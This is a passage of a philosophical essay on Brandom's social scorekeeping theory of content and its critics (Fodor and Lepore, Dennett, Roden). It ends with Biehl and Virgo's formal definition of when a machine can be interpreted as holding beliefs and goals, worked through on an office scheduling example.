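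When a person *undertakes* a commitment, others can *attribute* it to her. Brandom explains undertaking in terms of attributing. On his account, to undertake a commitment is to do something that makes it proper for others to attribute it. Each participant keeps score of everybody's commitments and entitlements, including her own. Brandom took this idea from Lewis's comparison of conversation to a game, but in Brandom's version there is no official score. Participants' scores differ because each person uses her own commitments to work out what follows from what others say.

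Suppose Ana needs a room at nine and asks Ben, the office manager, about room 4B. Ana has heard that the finance team cancelled its meeting there, but Ben hasn't. The table shows how Ana and Ben each score themselves and each other after every move.

| Move | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ben says that 4B is taken at nine. | Ben has a commitment to "taken" and, until somebody challenges him, an entitlement to it. Ana has a commitment and an entitlement to "free". | Ben has a commitment and an entitlement to "taken". Ana may now repeat it on his authority. |
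| Ana replies that it is free. | Ana's own standing is unchanged. Ben still has his commitment but now owes a reason. | Ana has a commitment to "free" and owes a reason. Ben must defend "taken". |
| Ben points to the finance team's booking. | Both have a commitment to "there is a booking". Ben has an entitlement to "taken", because bookings are usually genuine. Ana keeps "free". | Ben has his entitlement to "taken" back. Ana still owes a reason for "free". |
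| Ana says that the finance team cancelled and forgot to delete the booking. | Ana has given her reason. Ben has now heard it and has no entitlement to "taken". | Ben trusts Ana, so he takes over "cancelled" and loses his entitlement to "taken". Ana has an entitlement to "free". |
| Ben withdraws his claim and gives her the room. | Both have a commitment and an entitlement to "free". | Both have a commitment and an entitlement to "free". |

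After the third move, Ana treats Ben as entitled to a claim she considers false, which is how we ordinarily treat an honest mistake. If she had agreed with him, she would have treated him as *knowing* that the room was taken. For Brandom, saying that someone knows something means attributing a commitment and an entitlement to them and undertaking the same commitment oneself.

This kind of scorekeeping is recognition in the full sense, because Ana and Ben treat each other as able to be right or wrong and ask each other for reasons.

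### A linguistic picture that needs other people

In his third chapter, Brandom adopts Stalnaker's contrast between the pragmatic picture of thinkers as agents and the linguistic picture of them as speakers. He rejects the pragmatic picture as a starting point because explaining an action by beliefs and desires treats the agent as having reasons. A reason must be able to serve as a premise, and Brandom thinks something can do this only in relation to a practice of making and defending claims.

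He then divides theories of the linguistic kind into *analogical* and *relational* ones. Analogical theories hold that thoughts are like sentences, or that thinking is like speaking. Wilfrid Sellars, the American philosopher from whom Brandom learned most, presented a theory of this kind through a story about a genius called Jones, who explains his neighbours' behaviour by supposing that they have inner episodes resembling speech. Relational theories hold that a state can have propositional content only through its relation to speech, whether or not it resembles a sentence. Brandom's own theory is relational, and it treats a belief, roughly, as a commitment that the believer would acknowledge by making a claim.

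An analogical theory does not support the community claim, because a creature could have sentences in its head without ever meeting another creature. Stalnaker conceded that his Martians might be like this.

Davidson's theory is also relational, and Brandom used scorekeeping to fill in Davidson's argument that a believer can get the idea of a mistake only by interpreting others. When Ana attributes "4B is taken" to Ben and undertakes "4B is free" herself, she already distinguishes what somebody holds from what is so. She doesn't need the concept of belief to do this, because she shows her grasp of the distinction in how she keeps score.

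Ana can also express the distinction in how she reports Ben's belief. In a *de dicto* report, she says that Ben believes *that* 4B is taken, using words he would accept. In a *de re* report, she says that Ben believes *of a free room* that it is taken, where "a free room" expresses her own commitment and "taken" expresses his. Brandom uses these two forms to explain how thoughts can be *about* things, starting only from what people commit themselves to and attribute to others. This is a version of the dependence claim, since in a *de re* report the attributor chooses words to fit her own view of the world.

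One objection is that a difference between two people's scores is not the difference between opinion and truth, because both people may be wrong. Perhaps the finance team changed its mind again and is already sitting in 4B. Brandom replies that scorekeepers can allow for this. "Everyone in the firm agrees that 4B is free" doesn't imply that 4B is free, and anyone who keeps score properly will treat the two claims as having different consequences. This is a good explanation of how scorekeepers can have an idea of objective truth, but it doesn't show that scorekeeping is the only way to get one, and Davidson's argument needed that too.

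### Dogs, dinosaurs and chess computers

For Brandom, animals and simple machines have content only in relation to an interpreter. A dog can distinguish food from stones and a thermostat can respond to the cold, but neither can give or ask for reasons. Saying that the dog believes there is food in its bowl helps us make sense of what it does. The dog would still go to its bowl if every human vanished, but the concepts of food and bowl are ours, and so is the assumption that it acts for reasons. The same is true when we say that a chess computer wants to protect its rook, and it is true of the scheduling agent as long as people only predict what it will do and never hold it to a claim. Brandom calls such content *simple* and contrasts it with the *discursive* content of speakers, which derives from practices they themselves take part in.

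Shapiro (2004), in *Brandom on the Normativity of Meaning*, takes up Allan Gibbard's objection to this contrast that there is no single sense of "derives" in which a dog's contents derive merely from an interpreter's attitudes while a speaker's contents derive from speakers' attitudes. Shapiro suspects that Brandom has conflated explaining what we do when we attribute a content with explaining what having that content consists in.

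The objection is strong. When we attribute beliefs, we adopt the same attitude towards Ben as towards the dog, so in this respect neither depends on us more than the other. If an animal has beliefs only when somebody actually interprets it, dinosaurs believed nothing. If it is enough that an interpreter *could* correctly describe the animal as having beliefs, dinosaurs may have had plenty, and it is hard to see from whom they derived them.

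Brandom can still point to a real difference. To interpret Ben correctly, we have to say that he attributes commitments to others, and we don't have to say this about the dog. But this difference in what Ben and the dog can do doesn't yet show that the dog's contents belong to somebody else.

### Could one individual be enough?

The fifth step implies that nothing a solitary creature did could give its states original content. Suppose Crusoe, alone on his island, keeps a notebook. On Monday he writes that the goats are in the north field. On Tuesday he finds them in the south field, crosses out the entry, and notes that he shouldn't rely on tracks after rain. Tuesday's Crusoe attributes a commitment to Monday's Crusoe, refuses to share it, and finds that Monday's Crusoe was less entitled to it than he thought, much as Ana does with Ben.

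Brandom would object that Crusoe is answerable only to himself. Ben can choose whether to claim that 4B is taken, but once he has, he can't decide on his own what the claim commits him to, because Ana also has a say. If Crusoe alone decides what his entry committed him to, whatever he decides will be right, so he hasn't bound himself to anything.

But the goats' position doesn't depend on Crusoe, and he can also revise his assessment of the entry. On Wednesday he may find fresh tracks and conclude that the goats were in the north field on Monday after all and moved overnight. This would overrule his Tuesday assessment, just as a third colleague might overrule Ana. Ben can argue back and Monday's Crusoe can't, which matters to whether the assessment is fair, but it is less clear why it should matter to whether the entry had content.

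Brandom could reply that Crusoe's successive selves form a community. The claim would then concern points of view rather than individuals, and a single program might satisfy it if one part proposed bookings and another challenged them. If he instead insists on separate individuals, he needs a reason beyond the regress, which shows only that some attitudes must confer content without themselves being beliefs. Crusoe's crossing out his own entry seems as good a candidate as Ana's challenge to Ben.

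### Do inferences fix contents?

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore attacked the other main part of Brandom's theory, the view that a claim's content is its role in inference. They thought that a claim's content explains its role in inference instead. In their view, having the concept of a dog is being able to think about dogs, and what we are thinking about explains why we can infer that something is an animal if it is a dog.

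Fodor and Lepore (2001), in *Brandom's Burdens*, first ask which inferences fix a content. Brandom can't give the usual answer, that they are the inferences that are good in virtue of meaning alone, because he explains meaning by inference. He includes the inference from lightning now to thunder soon. But whether thunder follows lightning depends on the weather, and most of us know little about facts of that kind. If grasping a concept meant mastering every inference that the facts make good, Fodor and Lepore say, "only God has any concepts".

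Brandom gives two possible answers. The first, from Sellars, counts only inferences that would still hold in other circumstances. If the coin in my pocket were copper, it would melt at about 1,083°C, so the inference from being copper to melting at that temperature is part of the concept of copper. Putting a nickel coin in my pocket wouldn't make it copper, so the inference from being in my pocket to being copper doesn't count. The second answer, which follows W. V. Quine and which Brandom adopted in his book, counts every inference.

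Fodor and Lepore (2007), in *Brandom Beleaguered*, reply to the first answer with the example of a train due at six. If the train had been on time, it would have arrived by now, but surely that is not part of the concept of a train. Brandom accepts that, on Sellars's view, we change our concepts whenever we discover a law of nature. Fodor and Lepore find this absurd, since whoever discovered the specific gravity of water discovered something about water.

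The second answer makes it hard to see how people understand each other. No two people accept exactly the same inferences, so no two people would mean the same thing by anything. Brandom uses the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who thought that electrons orbit the nucleus. If Brandom means something else by "electron", it seems he can't even disagree. He has three replies:

- He and Rutherford can talk about the same things even if they say different things about them, just as a sun-worshipper and an astronomer both talk about the sun.
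- Their uses of the word overlap. Both apply "electron" when they see lightning, and both avoid a bare wire after calling it a "high voltage, high amperage electron flow".
- Understanding somebody doesn't require having the same meaning in one's head. It requires working out what a remark commits the speaker to, given what else he accepts, and what would follow from it given what one accepts oneself.

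The third reply is the most convincing. Ana rejects Ben's inference from the booking to the room's being taken, but she can follow him because she knows that he accepts it and why. Fodor and Lepore say that understanding is just being able to tell somebody what you have in mind and have them understand it, but this doesn't explain what their understanding consists in.

Their reply to the second point is better. They argue that "apply" and "avoid" already describe somebody with thoughts. Making the sound "lightning" during a storm doesn't by itself amount to applying the word to the lightning, nor does not touching a hot stove amount to avoiding it. They also object that nobody has explained similarity of meaning any better than sameness of meaning.

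Fodor and Lepore also object to Brandom's account of the word "and", on which anyone committed to P and to Q counts as committed to P & Q. They argue that this rule uses the idea of conjunction, so nobody could acquire the idea by learning the rule. If it is enough to behave as the rule requires, the behaviour also fits every equivalent rule, and nothing makes this rule, rather than another, the content of "and". Brandom can avoid the first half of this dilemma because, as *Brandom's Burdens* explains, he takes having a concept to be a kind of practical ability. A theorist can use "and" to describe what speakers do without supposing that they learned it from the description. The second half is harder to answer, and it resembles Kripke's question about what makes someone mean plus rather than quus.

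The last objection concerns how we understand new sentences. Fodor and Lepore hold that we do so because the meanings of words determine those of sentences, and that practical abilities don't combine in this way. Someone might be good at recognising pets and at recognising fish but hopeless at recognising pet fish. Brandom starts from whole sentences, because only they can serve as premises and conclusions. On his view, as *Brandom's Burdens* quotes it, when a community settles the correct use of some sentences, it also settles the use of the words in them, and so the use of new sentences made from the same words. He also groups words by whether swapping one for another ever turns a good inference into a bad one. This shows how he could get from sentences to words and back, but it answers the pet fish example only if he can also show that the abilities involved combine as the words do.

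Most of these objections don't affect the claim that only communities have content of their own. Inferences might fix contents in a solitary thinker, since a Martian that never speaks can still draw conclusions. And if inferences don't fix contents, someone could still argue that a community is necessary for content of another kind. The point about "avoid", however, applies equally to the third step of Brandom's argument. Hitting a man who has entered a hut isn't enough to punish him for entering it. The others must also, it seems, take him to have done wrong. If that is a thought with a content, the regress starts again.

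### How could the practice begin?

The same difficulty arises for a child's first language. Fodor and Lepore argue that if original content belongs to public language, we should be able to describe how a child learns to speak without mentioning anything the child believes, notices or tries to find out. They say that no philosopher they know of, including Brandom, has done this. Wittgenstein called the process training, but didn't explain how training could teach a language to a creature without a mind.

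Brandom's theory suggests a reply. Adults treat a child's noises as claims well before she can defend them. They correct her when she calls the cat a dog and ask her why she thinks it is raining. At first she only responds as trained, but she gradually learns to keep score herself. We can still say that a one-year-old is trying to find out what "dog" means, provided we mean it the way we do when we say what the chess computer wants. But if such talk only reflects our interpretation, something else must explain why the training works. Language models can be trained to produce fluent speech, and we can describe that training entirely as adjusting numbers. This gives us less reason to suspect that no such explanation could exist, although it doesn't tell us how children learn.

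The first scorekeepers are harder to explain, because they had no fluent adults to treat them as speakers. Brandom's appeal to practical attitudes is supposed to help, since people could have sanctioned one another before they had language. But he also holds that a sanction may depend on norms, for example when somebody who breaks a rule loses the right to attend a festival. He says it is "norms all the way down", and *Brandom's Burdens* notes that he stays neutral on whether talk of content could be replaced with purely physical terms.

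Brandom mostly sets aside the question of origins. *Making It Explicit* sets out what people must be doing to count as making claims, which doesn't require a history of how they came to do it. That is a legitimate aim, just as one can explain what money is without knowing who first used it. However, the argument against Searle needed practical attitudes that confer content without already having any. If describing those attitudes as punishing or permitting already attributes content to the people who have them, Brandom's account is circular, because it explains content through attitudes that already have it. Heath's *Brandom on the sources of normativity* describes the book's project as developing a theory of meaning from the idea of a social norm, used as a primitive concept. It calls the first chapter, in which Brandom introduces these attitudes, one of the least satisfactory parts of the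 book.

### What a defender of Stalnaker should answer

A defender of Stalnaker can reject the first step. If having a belief consists in being disposed to act in certain ways and having states that indicate certain facts, the office manager's beliefs don't depend on anybody treating him as a believer. The regress then never starts, so neither intrinsic content of Searle's kind nor a community is needed to stop it.

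Brandom would reply that we can learn from dispositions and causes only what a creature does, not what it *ought* to do or think given its beliefs. Stalnaker's optimal conditions do give him a standard of error, though he never fully explained them without mentioning contents. But Brandom also relies on a notion of when it is *proper* to attribute a commitment, which he doesn't explain in other terms, so neither has a clear advantage on this point.

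A better reply is to ask what makes a beating count as attributing a commitment. Brandom has to say that the members' dispositions, taken together, make it right to interpret the beating that way. But then a solitary Martian's dispositions could also make one interpretation of it right. When it expects to find water, digs, finds none and stops relying on the signs it had followed, it in practice treats its earlier state as a mistake. Brandom can't dismiss this just because the Martian has no concept of a mistake, since he doesn't require the people around the hut to have that concept.

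A defender of Stalnaker shouldn't borrow all of Fodor and Lepore's objections. Brandom points out that Stalnaker also starts from whole propositions and only afterwards explains what words contribute, so an argument that words must come first would count against both of them. Brandom has an advantage over Stalnaker in mathematics, because he can give different contents to truths that hold in all the same possible worlds if they play different parts in reasoning. A defender of Stalnaker could accept finer contents for this reason without accepting that only communities have content of their own, since a solitary Martian can reason too.

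The defender can also accept some of what Brandom says about norms. Shapiro keeps Brandom's account of what we do in attributing a meaning, which is to authorise certain moves, but rejects his account of what having a meaning consists in. Brandom argued for the second account by requiring that a theory of content let us derive how it is correct to use a claim. But he doesn't require us to derive when a sentence is true from whatever gives it its meaning. A sentence that says the room is taken is true if the room is taken, and there is nothing more to derive. Shapiro argues that the same holds for correct inference, which removes Brandom's main reason for thinking that norms of inference constitute content.

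A follower of Shapiro could accept a form of the treatment claim and reject the community claim. When Ana tells a colleague that Ben thinks 4B is taken, she may well be giving the colleague permission to hold Ben to it. But it wouldn't follow that she and the others make it true that Ben believes this by keeping score.

Stalnaker can accept most of what Brandom says about assertion, since his notion of common ground also requires speakers to keep track of one another's attitudes. Making a promise, answering a challenge and passing on a claim on one's own authority all require another person. If the Martian wrote "the water is under the ridge" in the sand, it would have nobody to tell, but it could still believe that the water was there and start digging.

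## Whether an outside interpreter must count the interpreted as thinkers, 1994 to 2017

Brandom's community claim is about what someone can *interpret* a community as having, and the interpreter may be an outsider. Ana and Ben, by contrast, work for the same firm and speak the same language, so neither has to wonder whether the other means anything. In the last chapter of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom argues that anyone who interprets strangers as having content of their own already treats them the way the strangers treat one another, and so counts them among "us".

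The creature watching a village from a hillside is an interpreter of this kind. Suppose that she grew up among others like her and travelled to the village alone, since on Brandom's view she would have no words of her own for interpreting the villagers if she had never belonged to a group.

### What the watcher has to look for

A man calls out to a woman who is about to cross a bridge. She calls something back, he points at some rotten planks, and she crosses at the ford instead. The watcher could treat the man's call as a signal, like a bird's alarm that makes other birds change course, or could say that he claimed the bridge was unsafe and gave the planks as his reason.

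Frápolli and Wischin (2019), in *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle*, interviewed Brandom about where this line falls. He thinks that some apes hold one another to norms, but that making claims also requires keeping separate track of commitments and entitlements, and passing both on by inference and by testimony. So the watcher should look at how the villagers respond if the man turns out to have been guessing. If they stop repeating his claim but still expect him to keep off the bridge, they are treating him as committed to the claim but not entitled to it. Brandom thinks there is a sharp line between creatures that do this and creatures that don't. He knows of no evidence that chimpanzees do it, and says that Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies them, agreed.

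### From interpreting to keeping score

If the villagers pass this test, Brandom's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To interpret the villagers as having content of their own, the watcher must interpret them as keeping score on one another.
2. She must therefore say which commitments they attribute, for example that the man's words committed him to the bridge's being unsafe.
3. Nothing that the villagers do, or are disposed to do, settles this by itself, because their behaviour fits many different norms.
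4. So she has to use her own words and rely on her own view of what follows from what.
5. But attributing commitments in one's own words, and assessing them by one's own lights, is what scorekeepers do.
6. So to interpret the villagers from outside is to keep score on them, and this treats them as able to be right or wrong and to have reasons.

The third step relies on a case like Kripke's "plus" and "quus". The villagers' warnings fit the norm "say this of unsafe bridges", but they also fit "say this of unsafe bridges built before next spring". The watcher chooses the first because she herself would group unsafe bridges together. When she uses the word "unsafe", she also brings in what she thinks follows from it, such as that loaded carts should be kept off too.

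The outside interpreter can also disagree with the villagers. If she has seen that the beams under the planks are sound, she may say that the man believes of a safe bridge that it is unsafe, much as Ana might report Ben's mistake about the room. The main difference is that she puts into words what the villagers may do only in practice. Brandom concludes that interpretation from outside amounts to the scorekeeping that goes on inside a community.

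But the third and fourth steps cause a difficulty. If the villagers' behaviour leaves open what they are committed to, and the watcher settles it in her own words, then their content seems to derive from her, just as a dog's is supposed to derive from its interpreters. Another watcher, who grouped bridges differently, might find other commitments in the same warnings. Brandom can answer that the villagers are in the same position with one another. The woman at the bridge also had to use her own judgement to interpret the man's words. This fairly answers the charge that the outsider has a special power, but it makes the villagers' content original only in the sense that it doesn't depend on any *particular* interpreter, which is a weaker sense than the community claim seemed to imply.

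### Does attribution presuppose recognition, or amount to it?

Brandom concludes that interpreting the villagers as speakers is treating them as able to be right or wrong and to have reasons. His argument doesn't require the watcher to recognise them as thinkers before she can say what they believe, as she would have to if attribution presupposed recognition. The argument also doesn't cover every attribution. She can say that a goat believes there is grass across the river, and predict that it will swim over, without asking what else the goat is committed to.

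Brandom says that we treat something as sapient *insofar as* we explain its behaviour by reasons, so his remark would apply to the goat to some degree. He contrasts a parrot that says "That's red" with a person who can also tell what follows from a thing's being red, what would be evidence for it and what it rules out. The watcher credits the goat with one short piece of reasoning when she explains its swim, but to interpret the villagers she has to suppose that they can criticise one another's reasoning. On this view, treating something as sapient comes in degrees, and it amounts to recognition only at the upper end.

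Even then, the watcher stands apart from the villagers. She can rely on the man's claim, and may keep off the bridge when she comes down for water at night. But she can't challenge him, because he doesn't know she is there, and she gives the villagers no opportunity to challenge her. She is like a spectator keeping score at a baseball game, who has to understand what counts as a run but isn't playing.

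Some people have kept this distance deliberately. Slave-owners in the American South listened to reports from the people they enslaved and acted on them, while courts there generally refused to hear enslaved people's evidence against whites. An owner who avoided a well because an enslaved woman told him the water was foul had understood her claim and relied on her being right. Brandom could say that the owner recognised her in practice and that the law contradicted what he did every day. That is a good reason to criticise the owner, but he could understand her fully and still deny her any right to question him. So interpreting a speaker amounts to recognising her as a thinker, and it gives the interpreter grounds to accept that he owes her reasons too, but it doesn't force him to accept it.

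### Recognising something that cannot recognise you

The villagers can't recognise the watcher because they don't know she exists, but she can still recognise them, just as a historian can recognise the writers of old letters. The goat, however, can't recognise anyone, so by the first step of the argument, the watcher can't interpret it as having content of its own. To have such content, a thing must be able to recognise somebody, but not necessarily its interpreter.

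In his writings on Hegel, Brandom requires more for membership of a community, since a person has standing in it only if the people she recognises also recognise her. So understanding the villagers doesn't make the watcher one of them. Her "we" includes the villagers if it means everyone she can treat as having reasons, but not if it means people who hold one another to account. The argument about outside interpretation supports only the first meaning.

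Parents who ask a toddler for reasons do something in between, since they treat her as someone who will soon be able to ask for theirs. An office that treated its scheduling agent this way would need grounds for expecting that the agent, too, would soon be able to ask for reasons.

### Reasons before anyone could give them

In "The Evolution of 'Why?'" (2010), Dennett asked how creatures that give and ask for reasons could have arisen from simpler ones. He answered that the simpler ones already had reasons of a kind. A newly hatched cuckoo, for instance, pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the chick will then get more food, but neither the chick nor anyone else needs to know this. Dennett had called such reasons *free-floating rationales* since 1983.

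In *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, Rouse describes a version of this account that Dennett published in 2014. It begins before life, with repeating processes such as tides and chemical cycles. Membranes happened to protect some chemical cycles from interference, so those cycles lasted longer, and things that were better at persisting and reproducing gradually emerged. Once such things exist, we can say that a part has its shape *because* this helps the whole to persist, and Dennett already counts that as a reason.

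Dennett agrees that people are unusual. The Theoretical Ecology Group's *The Evolution of "Why?"*, which announces a talk by him, says that only human beings can represent, pass on and criticise reasons. It also advises caution in interpreting the rest of life from our point of view, because nature's reasons are not just like ours. So Dennett can accept much of what Brandom says about the villagers. But on Dennett's account, the watcher can take the intentional stance towards both the goats and the villagers, and then attribute to the villagers some further beliefs about one another's reasons. She does not have to switch from prediction to a different kind of activity.

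Roden reports in *On Reason and Spectral Machines* that Dennett also used one of Brandom's own arguments against him. Brandom denies that a norm is just a regularity in what people do, because any stretch of behaviour fits many regularities. But sanctioning somebody is also behaviour, so the same problem applies to it. Roden gives the example of a ticket-taker, in a community without language, who opens a door to people with tickets. His behaviour fits a rule that ticket-holders can enter, a rule that only ticket-holders born within five miles can enter, and a rule that nobody can enter, in which case he is opening the door by mistake.

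Anandi Hattiangadi made the same objection and pointed out that having the ticket-taker judge who is entitled to enter would not help, because the regress would then start again.

This is a serious objection to any story on which sanctions turned creatures without thoughts into thinkers. It doesn't damage the argument about the watcher, which depends on behaviour fitting many norms. But that argument is hard to reconcile with such a story, because if sanctions enforce no definite norm until somebody interprets them, the first scorekeepers needed an interpreter when there was none.

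Rouse argues that natural selection also leaves open what an animal takes something to be, because it favours whatever keeps a lineage going. A prairie dog may dive into its hole when a child's kite casts a shadow. The philosopher Robert Cummins called this a mistake about a predator, but John Haugeland replied that we could equally well say that prairie dogs are easily spooked. Foraging bees steer by the sun, but they will accept in its place a green triangle 15 degrees across, about 30 times the width of the sun's disc. Natural selection doesn't settle what they take the sun to be.

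Rouse concludes that the activities of living things can succeed or fail, but that definite reasons came only with language, which also evolved. He accepts Dennett's evolutionary approach but draws a sharper line between people and other animals than Dennett does. Dennett could accept most of this, since he removed nearly all the content from the thermostat's beliefs and thought there might be no fact even about what Ella believed. He would still dispute that language makes reasons fully definite. Kripke's puzzle supports him on this point, because the woman who may mean quus by "plus" is a fluent speaker.

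### Has Brandom explained the interpreter?

Roden raises his objection while discussing possible posthumans, agents that descend from us through technology but have stopped being human. They might be altered people or machines that other machines designed. If Brandom is right, we already know that posthumans would have to talk and hold one another to norms to have thoughts of their own. Roden denies that we can know this.

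Brandom complained that Dennett left the interpreter unexplained. Roden thinks that Brandom does the same, because a group's sanctions fit too many norms to settle which one it follows. A defender might say that a group follows a norm if we would properly interpret it as doing so, or if an ideal interpreter who knew all about its behaviour would. But this brings back an interpreter without saying what it takes to be one. Roden concludes only that such theories explain too little, not that they are false. We know that we interpret one another, but we don't know which features of how we do it would apply to every possible mind.

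He imagines "hyperplastic" agents that can change their own structure in arbitrarily fine detail. Attributing beliefs and desires to such an agent would be useless for predicting what it would do after it rebuilt itself. Neither we nor the agent could interpret it in those terms, though there might be some other way to understand it.

The best answer to Roden is that Brandom doesn't need to explain norms from a standpoint outside all norms. A physicist could describe every sound and movement in the village without mentioning a norm, but to understand what the villagers are saying, the watcher has to describe what they are committed and entitled to. Brandom's theory is a description of this second kind. Brandom also explains what an interpreter is, namely a scorekeeper who has words, such as "believes that", for saying what scorekeepers do. *Making It Explicit* describes how people who already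 make claims could start using such words, so the interpreter is among the people the theory describes. The story of the hut then only has to illustrate what a norm is, not explain how norms arose from something else.

This is a good answer as long as we don't expect Brandom to explain norms in purely physical terms. But it gives Roden much of what he wanted. A theory of how *we* interpret one another may show whom we would count as a thinker, but it can't show that there are no thinkers of other kinds. Roden's hyperplastic agents are less convincing. If nobody, including the agent itself, could say that it did one thing in order to bring about another, Roden needs to explain why it is an agent and not a very changeable machine.

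### Building a speaker out of simpler abilities

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom asked whether an algorithm could build up the ability to talk from abilities that things without language can have. Long division is a simple example of building up an ability in this way. A pupil who can multiply and subtract needs only instructions about what to do and when, and she can have both skills before she is able to divide. Artificial intelligence in Brandom's sense would need a set of simpler abilities that meets two conditions:

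- A system could have each of them without being able to use a language.
- An algorithm that combined them would be enough for making claims and giving reasons.

Brandom doubted that there was such a set because of how speakers respond to new information. Suppose Ben infers from a booking that room 4B is taken. If he then hears that the finance team has cancelled, the inference is no longer good. If he also hears that the sales team has moved in, he has a new reason to think the room is taken. Reasoning is *non-monotonic* when a further premise can spoil a good inference. Almost any piece of news might bear on almost any belief, so a speaker can't check every possible connection and has to ignore nearly all of them. Researchers in artificial intelligence call a closely related difficulty the *frame problem*.

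Jerry Fodor defined a particle as a *fridgeon* if his fridge is switched on, so switching it on turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. Speakers can invent endless properties like this one, and they sensibly ignore them unless one matters. A dog doesn't ignore fridgeons, because it could never have considered them. Brandom concluded that only language users can selectively ignore such properties, so this can't be one of the simpler abilities the algorithm starts with.

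Brandom's argument is a reason to doubt that anybody could write down suitable rules for this ability, but it doesn't show that no algorithm could produce it. Long division isn't among the skills the pupil starts with either, yet an algorithm produces it. A program might consider only what its present task brings up, and look further when something goes wrong, so that it never had to dismiss fridgeons.

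Brandom suggested training as an alternative. A teacher sets an exercise, corrects the pupil's answer and chooses the next exercise accordingly. Pupils can learn an ability this way even if nobody can list the steps that produce it. Engineers train neural networks in a somewhat similar way, but a computer then runs the trained network by adding and multiplying numbers, which doesn't require a language. If such a network came to give and ask for reasons, Brandom would have been right about training but wrong to doubt that an algorithm could be enough.

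Speaking to Frápolli and Wischin in July 2018, Brandom saw no reason in principle why computers could not make claims and give reasons. Because he separates sapience from sentience, he rejects Searle's view that artificial intelligence requires consciousness. He called non-monotonic reasoning the biggest technical obstacle and wasn't sure that neural networks were suited to it, but he was speaking several years before millions of people began talking to language models.

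Brandom also thought it would be much harder for a group of computers to give meanings to their own messages, without any dealings with us, than for computers to join our practices and use words that already have meanings because of us. He added that the group could be programs running in a single machine. This makes it harder for him to insist that sharing one body prevents Crusoe's successive selves from forming a community.

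He described computers as already "second-class members" of our community, because we rely on them as reporters. When the scheduling agent reports that 4B is taken, Ana can plan around it just as if Ben had told her. But if the report is wrong, she will ask the maintenance engineer what happened. The watcher on the hillside also relies on what the villagers say without asking them for reasons, but she can see that they ask one another. Suppose that two firms share a room and their scheduling agents exchange messages about it. To decide whether those messages have content of the agents' own, an outsider could look for what the watcher looked for. The outsider could check whether an agent that finds out the other only guessed stops passing the claim on but still treats the other as committed to it.

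## Mathematical definitions of when a process has beliefs and goals, 2017 to 2026

Several mathematicians and computer scientists have asked when we may describe a process as having beliefs and pursuing a goal, given how it responds to its inputs. This narrower question concerns one system at a time, whereas an outsider has to watch two scheduling agents together to find out whether they hold each other to their claims. The answers don't refer to communities or speech. Most follow Dennett in treating the description as a stance, but they define it precisely enough to prove how many descriptions fit the same process.

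### Matching a machine to a decision problem

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a *stochastic Moore machine*, a model general enough to represent the digital computers that control most artificial agents. It consists of:

- a set M of internal states m, a set I of inputs i and a set O of outputs;
- an update rule μ(m′ | i, m), the probability that the machine moves from state m to state m′ when it receives i;
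- a function ω, which gives the output ω(m) for each state m.

Nothing here mentions belief. Beliefs and goals come from a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which is a standard model of making decisions without seeing everything that matters. It consists of:

- a set H of hidden states h, such as the room's being taken or free;
- a set of actions a, which are here the machine's outputs, and a set of sensor readings, which are here its inputs;
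- a rule κ(h′, i | h, a), the probability that after action a in hidden state h, the hidden state becomes h′ and the reading i arrives;
- a reward r(h, a) for taking action a in hidden state h.

The solution to a POMDP is a policy π\* that maps each belief about the hidden state to the action with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less.

An *interpretation map* ψ connects the machine to the decision problem. According to the interpretation, a machine in state m gives the hidden state h the probability ψ(h | m). The map has to meet two conditions. The first is *consistency*. Whenever the machine can move from m to m′ on receiving i, its new belief must be

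ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ κ(h′, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m) ÷ Σ κ(h″, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m)

The upper sum, over h, is the probability that i arrives and the hidden state is now h′. The lower sum, over h and h″, is the probability that i arrives at all, so this is Bayes's rule. The condition doesn't apply to inputs that have probability zero under the model. The second condition is *optimality*, ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m)), meaning that the machine always takes the best action given the belief we attribute to it.

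Biehl and Virgo show that such machines exist by building one from a decision problem that Sondik solved in 1978. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of the first of two hidden states. If the state is 0.5 and the machine receives the first input, the state becomes 0.648, as Bayes's rule requires. The definition allows only exact updating, so it excludes a machine that rounds its numbers.

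They propose using the word *agent* for the machine together with its POMDP, so the interpretation is part of what makes something an agent. Neither the hidden states nor the rewards need to exist physically, and the machine never receives the rewards.

### The scheduling agent at 50 and 90 per cent

To apply the definition, let the scheduling agent's internal state be a single number d, which is the number of times the calendar has shown a booking at nine minus the number of times it has shown none. The agent starts at d = 0. It outputs a provisional meeting time, which is ten o'clock if d is above 0 and nine o'clock otherwise.

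In the decision problem, the room is either taken or free at nine, and this doesn't change. Each reading of the calendar is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Choosing nine o'clock loses 10 points if the room is taken and nothing if it is free, while choosing ten o'clock always loses 6 points.

We attribute to the agent at d = 0 a belief of 50 per cent that the room is taken. If the calendar then shows a booking, the new belief is

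0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

so at d = 1 the agent must believe to 90 per cent that the room is taken. A second booking takes the belief to 98.8 per cent, whereas a reading of "free" would return it to 50. The agent's choices are also optimal. At 50 per cent, nine o'clock costs 5 points on average, which is less than 6. At 90 per cent it costs 9, so the agent should choose ten o'clock, and it does. It can't gain anything by planning ahead, because its provisional choice affects neither the room nor later readings.

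In a real calendar, a forgotten booking shows up every time the agent looks, so two readings may be no better than one, in which case 98.8 per cent would be overconfident. The interpretation would still meet both conditions, because they concern the calendar in the model. Biehl and Virgo deliberately require beliefs to be consistent, but do not require them to be correct.

### Reversing the calendar and the goal

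In a second interpretation of the same machine, each reading of the calendar is *wrong* 90 per cent of the time and the agent wants a clash. Nine o'clock now loses the agent 10 points if the room is free and none if it is taken, while ten o'clock still loses it 6.

| State d | Agent's choice | Belief that the room is taken, first interpretation | Belief that the room is taken, second interpretation |
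|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | nine | 10% | 90% |
| 0 | nine | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | ten | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | ten | 98.8% | 1.2% |

On the second interpretation, an agent that sees a booking concludes that the room is probably free. Choosing nine o'clock would probably fail to produce a clash and would lose 9 points on average, so the agent chooses ten. Both interpretations satisfy the definition exactly. The second is a numerical version of the reversed beliefs and desires that Stalnaker excluded by appealing to indication. Biehl and Virgo can't exclude it that way, because whether an interpretation is consistent depends only on the machine, not on its actual surroundings.

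### Attributing goals from behaviour alone

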